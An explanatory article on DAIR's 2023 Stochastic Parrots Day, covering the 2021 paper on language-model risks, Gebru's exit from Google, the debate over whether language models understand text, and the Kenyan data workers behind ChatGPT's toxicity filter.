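# Stochastic Parrots Day: DAIR's March 2023 event and its organisers' case against AI hype and longtermism

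## The 2021 paper and the event that marked its second anniversary

Stochastic Parrots Day was a free online event about large language models (LLMs), the programs that generate the text in ChatGPT and similar products. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) hosted it on 17 March 2023 to mark the second anniversary of a paper about the risks of LLMs. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru had founded DAIR in 2021 to do AI research independent of large technology companies. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that joins up word sequences by probability, without reference to meaning. Gebru's listed co-authors were Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington; Angelina McMillan-Major, a doctoral student there; and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical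 AI team with Gebru and who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

The event is of interest mainly because of the paper and the date. According to DAIR's event page, the American Dialect Society later made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year. Bender's running list of press coverage of *Stochastic Parrots* includes articles in seven languages besides English. OpenAI had released GPT-4 three days before the event, and two weeks after it the four authors published a statement against an open letter that called for a pause in training the largest AI systems.

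### Language models in 2021

To train a language model, developers give a program text with a piece hidden, and the program assigns a probability to each candidate for the missing piece. The essay *In defense of stochastic parrots* gives the example "Four score and", with "seven" hidden. The first guesses are random. After each batch, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word more probable. Over very many repetitions, the parameters come to reflect which words tend to follow which, and in what contexts. To write, the program picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers of chat systems now follow training on prediction with further rounds, in which people's ratings or automatic checks favour some answers over others.

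Bender and colleagues define a language model by this prediction task alone, so their term covers components of 1980s speech recognisers as well as GPT-3. By 2021, the models had become much larger. BERT, a Google model of 2019, had 340 million parameters and was trained on 16 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes, and Google's Switch-C (2021) had 1.57 trillion and 745 gigabytes. In two years, the number of parameters had grown more than four thousand times and the amount of text nearly fifty times. Earlier designs had stopped improving noticeably when developers added parameters, but the Transformer, the network design behind all three models, kept improving. Bender and colleagues expected developers to go on enlarging it for as long as doing so improved results.

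Their paper reports no new experiments. It brings together earlier studies and asks, in effect, who pays for the growth.

### Energy and money

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discusses environmental cost first. Its main figures come from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one Transformer with "neural architecture search", an automatic search through many candidate designs, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. Training BERT once needed about as much energy as a flight across the United States. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), which summarises an early draft, adds Strubell's figure of 1,438 pounds (about 650 kilograms) of carbon dioxide for a version of BERT.

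The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 400. The larger one is for a resource-intensive way of designing a model, so it is wrong to quote it as the figure for training "a language model". The smaller one is no guide to the largest models either, because BERT is tiny beside Switch-C and developers train a model many times before they release it.

Strubell's group estimated that improving English-to-German translation by 0.1 points in BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing power used for the largest deep-learning models had grown 300,000-fold in six years. Such costs shut out researchers without rich employers. Bender's group wanted papers to report energy use and to treat efficiency as a result worth publishing.

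"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" focuses on who is harmed by large language models and who benefits. Climate change reaches poor and marginalised communities first, while the benefits of English-language models go to people who can buy the devices and who speak the right variety of English. The paper asks whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, much of which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable models for their language, Dhivehi.

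Electricity use has since become a major public issue. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (April 2026). In November 2026 the agency projected that the total would roughly double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the projected increase, or nearly 400 terawatt-hours a year.

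These totals support treating energy as a first-order matter, as the paper did when few others in the field measured it. They do not support any particular claim about language models, because data centres also store files, stream films and process payments, and AI facilities run image, video and recommendation systems as well as LLMs. The totals do not separate training from use, so they cannot settle the paper's conjecture that running a widely used model might take far more energy than training it. They also do not measure carbon emissions, which depend on the power source. The question about the Maldives is one of fairness, and answering it requires evidence of who benefits and who is harmed as well as a global total.

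### Training data and its documentation

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that even a collection of text as large as the web does not represent everybody, because some people drop out at each step, from who gets online to what the filters remove.

Their best-known example is GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. OpenAI gathered its training text by following links that users had posted on Reddit, a discussion site. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. These figures describe the people who chose the links, not those who wrote the linked pages, so they are evidence of skewed selection, a weaker finding than skewed authorship. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls.

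OpenAI then compounded the earlier selection when it filtered a huge web crawl for GPT-3, training a classifier to pick out documents that resembled GPT-2's data. Nobody measured what else the classifier threw away. The developers of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, another collection, discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad words". Most of the words concern sex, so the filter removes pornography, but "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that it would probably also remove some pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another, including pages that reclaim slurs or describe LGBTQ people positively.

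"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also warns that language models can fall behind social change. Social movements change how people talk, and the paper cites work on how Black Lives Matter altered Wikipedia's coverage of past police shootings. A model trained once keeps the older usage, an effect the paper calls "value-lock". The paper doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to keep up. The largest companies have since been able to afford to replace their models frequently, but training on a newer crawl of the web is not the careful updating the paper meant.

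"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites measurements of the resulting bias. One group found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Another found that models like GPT-3 could produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts, and that GPT-2's training data included 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. The paper also describes the limits of such audits. Automatic toxicity detectors tend to rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it names a marginalised group, and auditors have to know in advance which groups to check, a choice that usually follows American law.

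This leads them to the idea of "documentation debt", which a developer takes on when a dataset is both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. Without documentation, nobody can trace a harm to its source or hold anyone responsible for it. They propose budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much data as that budget covers. This is perhaps the paper's most demanding proposal. Taken literally, it would have ruled out GPT-3 unless OpenAI had paid for curation on the same scale as collection.

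### Misdirected research and fluent text

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that large language models diverted research effort. After BERT's success, researchers worked hard on testing large models on benchmarks of language understanding, then on building harder benchmarks once the models had beaten the old ones. In the paper's sample of work from three leading conferences since 2018, about 26% of papers cited BERT. The paper holds that the models did well by manipulating the form of language without access to its meaning, as Bender had argued earlier with Alexander Koller, and that high scores were therefore weak evidence of progress towards understanding. Meanwhile, fewer people worked on methods suited to small, well-curated datasets and to the many languages with little text online.

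The last group of risks comes from how readers respond to fluent text. They imagine a writer with beliefs and intentions, and fill in meaning accordingly. The paper reproduces an example from two researchers on extremism, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse. GPT-3 continued a short question-and-answer exchange about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force, with a long biography of the group's leader, including dates and commands. Readers can't tell from the style which details are true, and no person vouches for them.

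"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" traces several harms to the fluency of language models' output. Biased text can reinforce stereotypes in its readers and then enter the training data of later models. Extremists could easily fill a recruitment forum with invented sympathisers. In machine translation, fluent output hides mistakes. The paper cites a 2017 case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. It also lists a risk unrelated to fluency. Large models can reproduce personal information from their training data when prompted in the right way, and an earlier study had found larger models more vulnerable than smaller ones.

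The 2017 case involved a short phrase and an older kind of system, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it shows how dangerous LLMs are. Most of the other harms were forecasts in 2021, supported by laboratory demonstrations.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asked researchers to weigh energy and money before choosing a project, to assemble data for a purpose, and to publish what a dataset contains and whom it might hurt, but it did not ask for a ban. It recommended "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes, and "value sensitive design", a set of methods for finding out what the people affected by a technology care about. It also considered the objection that moving away from larger models might hurt deaf people, because those models had improved the speech recognition used for automatic captions. It answered that there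 were other ways to improve captions, and that if large models did prove essential, developers might watermark synthetic text so that others could detect it. It was stricter about systems built to pass as human, and called such work "a bright line" in ethical AI development.

### The departures from Google

The paper might have been read only by specialists. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and that one academic who saw the submitted version thought it "middle of the road".

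Bender (2022), in *When the media comes calling*, gives the dates. Gebru wrote to her on 8 September 2020 to ask whether she knew of any papers on the risks of large language models. Bender knew of none and proposed that they write one. The team submitted it on 7 October, after it had gone through Google's internal approval. In *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits three Google researchers besides Gebru and Mitchell with contributing to the paper: Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. On 18 November Google told its employees to retract the paper or take their names off it.

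According to Simonite, Gebru's manager received a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it to her but not send it. She replied with six pages, then offered to remove her name if Google disclosed who had reviewed the paper and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise, she would leave after she had time to prepare her team. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women, accusing the company of "silencing marginalized voices". On 2 December a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, rejected her terms and wrote: "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." Kacholia also cited the mailing-list message as conduct unfit for a manager.

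Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and that the company had accepted (Fortune, 2020). The two sides agree on much of the sequence of events but disagree about whether a conditional offer to leave later counts as a resignation if the employer makes the departure immediate. Gebru's description seems more natural given the facts that Simonite reports.

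Dean wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased, and that the authors had given reviewers only a day. MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention such work but judged it insufficient. It also quoted Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, who said the company had checked his submissions for sensitive disclosures but never for the quality of the literature review. Outside referees accepted the paper on 17 December. Missing citations are an ordinary reason to revise a paper, but they do not explain an order to withdraw it. It remains unclear who gave that order and why.

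Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 after she ran a script to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. It fired her on 19 February, citing violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential documents. Her lawyers said the company fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 14 December 2020, Gebru concluded that AI needed far more independent research, supported by sources other than corporations and the American military. She launched DAIR exactly a year after leaving Google, with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center (SiliconANGLE, 2021). "AI needs to be brought back down to earth," she said in the founding announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute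 On Anniversary of Ouster*.

### The programme of 17 March 2023

Bender, Gebru and Mitchell organised the anniversary event, which ran from 3pm to 7pm UK time. DAIR's video archive holds recordings of four sessions. The archive is best known for Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (2023), the show in which Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna debunk exaggerated claims about AI.

| Session | Speakers | Moderator | Length |
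|---|---|---|---|
| A Retrospective With "Stochastic Parrots" Authors | Angelina McMillan-Major, Timnit Gebru, Emily M. Bender | Margaret Mitchell | 51 min |
| AI Hype vs. Reality | Asmelash Teka Hadgu, Mark Riedl, Belzie Mont-Louis | Emily M. Bender | 55 min |
| On Worker Exploitation, Data Theft, and the Centralization of Power | "Richard", Milagros Miceli, Safiya Noble | Timnit Gebru | 55 min |
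| What's Next? A Call To Action | Sarah Andrew, Steven Zapata, Nanjala Nyabola | Angelina McMillan-Major | 56 min |

The guests came mostly from outside the large AI companies. One session was on AI hype, the authors' term for claims that overstate what AI systems can do or describe them as persons. Hadgu spoke there as co-founder of Lesan AI, which builds machine translation for Amharic and Tigrinya, Riedl as a professor at Georgia Tech, and Mont-Louis as an instructional coach at a Boston school. Richard, who gave only his first name, is a Kenyan data worker, one of the people companies pay to label and filter the material behind systems such as ChatGPT. Miceli studies that kind of work, and Noble wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, a book about search engines and race. The speakers in the last session were Andrew, legal director of the campaign group Avaaz; Zapata, an illustrator who campaigns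 about image generators; and Nyabola, a political analyst from Nairobi.

DAIR's written descriptions of the three guest sessions list subjects and names but no arguments, and there is no transcript. More is on record about the paper's authors. VentureBeat quoted Mitchell on the paper's timing. She had seen that language models were about to take off and that researchers had no paper on the harms to cite: "we have to do this right now or that citation won't be there." She feared that the discussion would otherwise fail to acknowledge even the obvious risks. Gebru said the paper had missed the number of people companies would need to moderate toxic text. McMillan-Major returned to watermarking as work still to be done. Bender complained that developers were ignoring the risks while claiming to build "something that really understands".

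DAIR counts 3,300 attendees and 137 works discussed. The second number is a little high, because DAIR's *Stochastic Parrots Day Reading List* contains several duplicates, the websites of a number of organisations and a list of recommended journalists. The artist and researcher Mirabelle Jones assembled the reading list from links that people posted in the chat, and it is still the best guide to what the audience had in mind. The links begin with the paper and related work, move to hidden labour and content moderation, then to teaching and writing with ChatGPT, and end with law, data rights and trade-union organising. That order suggests that the session on workers came second. The list also includes OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 and an article about the company's refusal to disclose how it had built the model.

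Neither longtermism nor existential risk appears in the session descriptions, the titles on the reading list or VentureBeat's report, though someone may well have raised them during the nearly four hours of talk. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The closest entries on the reading list are a post about truthfulness from LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss existential risk, and two links to *Better Without AI*, a web book about AI's dangers. Gebru had already commented publicly on one part of the subject. Simonite quotes an earlier text in which she wrote, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world", and said she worried instead about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers.

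The event also could not have been a reply to the call for a pause, because the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published its pause letter only at the end of March, after the event. ArnoldIT's *When Dumping an Employee Yields a Conference* (2023), a blog post of 20 February, already quoted the event's announcement, so the organisers had fixed the date before GPT-4 came out on 14 March. The four authors answered the letter on 31 March, and Bender and Hanna devoted part of their show to it on 7 April.

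## The claim that language models do not understand text

At Stochastic Parrots Day, VentureBeat reported, Bender criticised developers for claiming to be building something that "really understands" and for neglecting the risks. The hype panel contrasted such claims with experience in translation (Hadgu), research (Riedl) and schools (Mont-Louis). The criticism about risks would hold even if the models did understand text. The claim that they don't needs a separate argument, and Bender had published one the year before the 2021 paper.

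### Form and meaning

The argument grew out of a Twitter dispute in 2018 that some linguists call the Semantics Megathread, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned it into a conference paper. (NLU stands for natural language understanding, and Alexander Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University.)

They use "form" to mean any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page, sounds, hand movements or characters in a file. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, it is a set M ⊆ E × I of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which is what a speaker is trying to convey or bring about by using e. Understanding e means recovering i. Someone who says "Open the window!" has a particular window in mind, and a listener who understands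 knows which one.

Conventional meaning, the part that stays constant whenever people use an expression, lies between the words and the speaker's intent. A listener gets from the words to their conventional meaning, then uses knowledge of the situation and the speaker to guess the intent. Bender and Koller borrow the example "Never ask two China trips to the same party" from the psychologist Herbert Clark. The listener has to work out, without help from a dictionary, that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China.

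The argument then runs as follows:

1. To understand language is to get from an expression to what a speaker intends by it, and that intent concerns something outside language.
2. Developers train a language model on form alone.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out how expressions relate to intents, or even to conventional meanings.
4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning, and does not understand.

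If this is right, more text and computing power will not help models understand language. Bender and Koller accepted that models learn "some reflection of meaning" that is very useful in applications, and that models might become parts of a system that does understand. Their conclusion follows from their premises, so anyone who rejects it has to dispute a premise.

### The octopus

Their main illustration is a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but is good at spotting statistical patterns. In time it learns to predict how B will answer A. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

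O handles small talk well, because it is mostly social and only has to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one. O has never come across a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that B answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply, which satisfies A. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks B how to make a weapon. O does not know what the words refer to and cannot help. Bender and Koller write that A would have noticed the deception at this point if the bear had not eaten her first.

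The catapult episode illustrates the 2021 paper's later warning about readers, since A supplies all the meaning in O's reply. *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article by Bender (2026), gives a real case. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that mostly turned users' statements into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so he would not see her conversations with it. A plausible exchange is therefore poor evidence that a program understands. This part of the argument does not depend on any premise about what models can learn, and it is as sound now as it was in 2020.

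With the bear episode, Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The philosopher John Searle, in his "Chinese Room" thought experiment of 1980, imagined a person who answers questions in Chinese flawlessly by following rules, without understanding any of them. Bender and Koller doubt that a machine could perform that well, which makes their view easier to check than Searle's. When they gave GPT-2 the bear prompt, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

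Current chatbots give usable advice about bears. One reason they do better than O is that developers train them on survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks, while O had only two people to listen to. Bender and Koller had tried to answer this objection in advance. They wrote that O may listen for as long as it likes, but people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. They overlooked that a learner can generalise, using regularities in what it has heard to answer new questions. The story still supports the narrower conclusion that O could not pick out a coconut from a pile of objects.

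### What a model can learn from text

The bear episode also tests two abilities at once, connecting words with things and inventing a weapon, so Bender and Koller offer a cleaner case. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, but gives it no compiler and no record of any program's output. The model must then run a program. Bender and Koller agree that this test is "patently unfair", and their point is that it is unfair because the training data lacks what the test requires.

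Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that pair inputs with the correct outputs. Bender and Koller agreed but replied that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. It would then have partial "grounding", a link between form and what the form is about.

Developers did not need to build in anything of the kind. Later models learned to predict the output of short programs through ordinary training on text, which includes a lot of code printed next to its results. If such material counts as grounding, web text contains more than form, and the second premise is false of the models people build. If it does not count, the models learned something from form that Bender and Koller thought could not be learned from it.

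Defenders of the models sometimes reply that people are no different. OpenAI's Sam Altman tweeted in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender and Koller have the better evidence on this point. They cite a study of Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television and did not learn German, and another in which English-learning babies learned Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a speaker but not from television or radio. Children seem to need someone who attends to the same things they do to learn a language. This evidence does not show that machines need this too, since they learn by a different procedure and from vastly more text.

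Researchers have also looked for meaning inside the models. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of a board. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. The network had learned a working model of the board from form alone. But Othello is an easy case, because a list of moves completely determines the state of the board, whereas no text completely determines the state of the world.

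In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced how a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Inside the model they found a pattern that stood for Texas, a word absent from the prompt. When they swapped it for the pattern for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. That looks more like an intermediate step in reasoning than a memorised phrase. The same study also supports Bender's warning about fluent text. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its output described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. Their technique gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

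Work published in 2026 suggests that the insides of models are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

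None of this shows that a model trained on text alone can connect its internal patterns with actual things. A person could draw an accurate map of a town from overheard directions without knowing which town it was. But the findings do count against a stronger claim in the 2021 paper, that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading, defends the claim by distinguishing the state of the world from the picture of it that arises from how people write. The distinction is reasonable, but in making it he concedes that the model contains some kind of picture of the world, while the 2021 paper says the text is not grounded in any.

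### Training on more than text

The second premise is no longer true of most commercial systems in 2026. Developers train them on images as well as text, and then on ratings and checks of their answers. Bender and Koller allowed for this case, writing that a system trained with added grounding data can conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represents what speakers intend. Their argument does not apply to such systems, so it does not settle whether they understand.

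Under Bender and Koller's definition, communicative intents can concern abstract worlds such as bank accounts and computer file systems. This matters more now than it did in 2020, because an AI agent told to rename a folder can rename it, inspect the result and correct a mistake. Unlike O, the octopus in their thought experiment, which never touched a coconut, the agent has access to the things the words are about for this part of language.

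Salvaggio is not persuaded by a similar case, in which a chatbot can now look up whether a train has left the station. The train's position reaches the model as more text, so he thinks little changes at the level of meaning. Yet a dispatcher may also know the position only from a screen. The dispatcher has presumably seen a train at some point, and it is hard to say how much of the understanding depends on that. Salvaggio finds it harder to accept the 2021 paper's claim that the text does not rest on any model of the reader's state of mind, because an industry tunes these systems to suit an imagined reader. In Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks*, he prefers "stochastic flocks" to "stochastic parrots" as a description of systems made up of several agents.

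### Whether the definition settles the question

Some critics reject the first premise. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, argued in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022) that meaning comes in degrees and consists of a word's connections to objects or to other words. His example is the shehnai, an Indian wind instrument. Someone who has held one and heard it played has a rich grasp of the word. Someone who has only been told that it is like an Indian oboe still grasps part of its meaning, through links to India, reeds and music. By this standard, a model trained on text has some understanding of many words.

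Bender and Koller anticipated the complaint and answered that they had made their definition as general as they could, and that an account of meaning confined to language misses what language is for. Their definition alone does not rule out understanding in a system trained on text, because a learner might infer facts about the outside world from text. Only the third premise excludes that. But the definition encourages an all-or-nothing verdict. Bender and Koller grant that models capture an incomplete reflection of meaning, and Manning would call much the same thing partial meaning, so to that extent they disagree only about what to call it.

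The dispute over whether language models understand text would be easier to settle if both sides agreed on what evidence could change their minds. Bender and Koller named one candidate, translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired translations. They wrote that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that the result might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

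In her encyclopedia article, Bender leans the other way. She discusses a sentence about police who denied protesters a permit "because they feared violence", and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". To choose the right French pronoun, a translator must know who feared or advocated violence. She writes that systems can approximate this from surface patterns, but that in general it requires understanding. If a critic can always attribute success to surface patterns, it is hard to see what result would count against the claim. Users of Hadgu's Tigrinya translator, meanwhile, mainly need to know how often it will get the pronoun right.

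### What the models have since done

Bender debated the question in March 2025 with Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher and lead author of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on LLMs' abilities. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), she said that the claim that LLMs understand text is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, including open training data. Without that data, she said, a good answer may show only how closely a system models the text it was trained on. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding. He thought that LLMs might make breakthroughs in mathematics, but that people would not accept these breakthroughs until they could fully understand what the chatbot had found.

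Such a breakthrough came fourteen months later, in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square give four such pairs, while a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles with unit sides gives five. For large numbers of points, Erdős found that a suitably scaled grid gives a count that grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

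Nobody had a disproof for the model to copy, so Bender's worry about hidden training data is much weaker here than with benchmarks. Bender also argues that claims about capabilities extrapolate from finite tests, and are unsupported unless someone has a theory of how the system beats chance. A proof does not need such a theory, because mathematicians can check it line by line without knowing how anyone found it.

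The objection does apply to predictions about the next problem. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

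Bender could accept all these proofs and still deny that the model understands them. A computer can check a formal proof by its form alone, so mathematics is perhaps the field where a system can achieve the most without understanding. However, the charge of "hype" has held up poorly as a claim about what models can do. Anyone who correctly predicted in March 2023 that language models would soon settle famous open problems would have been an obvious target for the panel.

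*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested the everyday reliability of 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. The drop is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will get five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time. It still matters to a school like Mont-Louis's, where many pupils may ask the same question in slightly different words.

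Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. A weakness in connecting words with what is in a picture is roughly what one would expect from Bender and Koller's argument, since the models learn mostly from text. But the models answered most of the questions correctly, so they did not show the complete inability that the argument implies for systems that learn from text alone.

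### Bender's clarifications

Both Bender and Mitchell returned to the phrase in 2026. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) explains it as a name for a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that LLMs, which produce fluent language, are intelligent. She is right that this inference is bad, and it would be bad even if LLMs were intelligent. Her point therefore holds regardless of what models can do, but for the same reason it cannot show that they do not understand.

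In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, a May 2026 post replying to critics, Bender says that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis that could be refuted. She also says that the word "stochastic" already allows for new combinations, and that models trained on images as well as text may understand in a very thin sense.

The point about new combinations is fair, because joining words by probability can produce sentences that nobody has written before. A critic who points only to novel output has therefore misread the 2021 definition. But the definition also includes the word "haphazardly", which does not fit the disproof of Erdős's conjecture well.

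The claim that a description cannot be refuted is harder to accept, since descriptions can be inaccurate. Bender told WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* in 2024 that the phrase was meant to "make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". That notion is either true or false, and in 2020 she and Koller had argued for it and described the kind of test that a system without meaning would fail.

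The concession about images agrees with the 2020 paper, which allowed for this kind of training. It agrees less well with the encyclopedia article, which Bender had drafted by January 2026 and published in June. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all accept images, but she writes there that the models behind them are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form".

Her remarks in a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College are even harder to reconcile with the post. According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well ask a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. She added that letting a model look up documents before it answers would not fix this, because the output would still be papier-mâché, even if it were made of good data.

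Taken literally, the remark is false, because language models have scored 96% on an exam and disproved a conjecture that had stood for eighty years, and a Magic 8 Ball could do neither. She may have meant that next-word prediction does not select for truth, so the same process produces both correct and invented answers. That is a reasonable description of a model trained only to predict text, and a good reason to check its output. It does not describe systems that developers have also trained, over many rounds, by rewarding correct answers.

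## Data workers, undisclosed training data and the remedies proposed

After a language model is trained to predict text, further training depends partly on people who write, rate and label examples. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) barely mentions these workers. At the event, Gebru called their exploitation "one thing I didn't see at all", VentureBeat reported. She had already addressed it in an October 2022 essay, *The Exploited Labor behind Artificial Intelligence*, written with Milagros Miceli and Adrienne Williams of DAIR.

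The omission is a little surprising, because the paper's main remedy creates this kind of work. Developers would collect only text that they have curated, which requires people to read it.

### Labelling text for ChatGPT

The best-documented case is an OpenAI contract in Kenya. GPT-3 often produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. Perrigo explained in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), an investigation for TIME, that even hundreds of people would have needed decades to read its training data. OpenAI instead had people label a sample of passages describing sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and used the labels to train a second program to recognise such text. It built this detector into ChatGPT to catch toxic answers before users saw them, and could also use it to remove toxic text from the training data of later models.

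From November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco company with an office in Nairobi, under three contracts worth about $200,000. About three dozen workers read them. Some passages described child abuse, murder or torture in detail. The workers and Sama gave different accounts of the conditions:

| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
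| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers were offered only group sessions | Individual and group sessions, available at any time |

A worker who labels 250 passages in a shift has about two minutes for each, while one who labels 70 has nearly eight. Perrigo interviewed four anonymous workers, three of whom gave the higher figures. The evidence on pay is stronger because he also saw payslips and internal documents. All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

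OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the detector. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and team leaders.

Cost can't have been much of an obstacle to better pay. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. By Perrigo's figures, an extra $2 for each of those hours would have at least doubled the workers' take-home pay and cost $32,000 before tax. When his article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly negotiating with investors at a valuation of $29 billion.

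Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It had also begun to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI, and it said it withdrew after OpenAI sent instructions that included illegal categories. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child abuse. Most of the labellers moved to lower-paid work. One recalled telling managers that the job had been "a way to provide for our families". The remark suggests that ending a contract is a poor remedy for the people who depend on it, though it doesn't excuse the conditions.

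### How clients shape the labels

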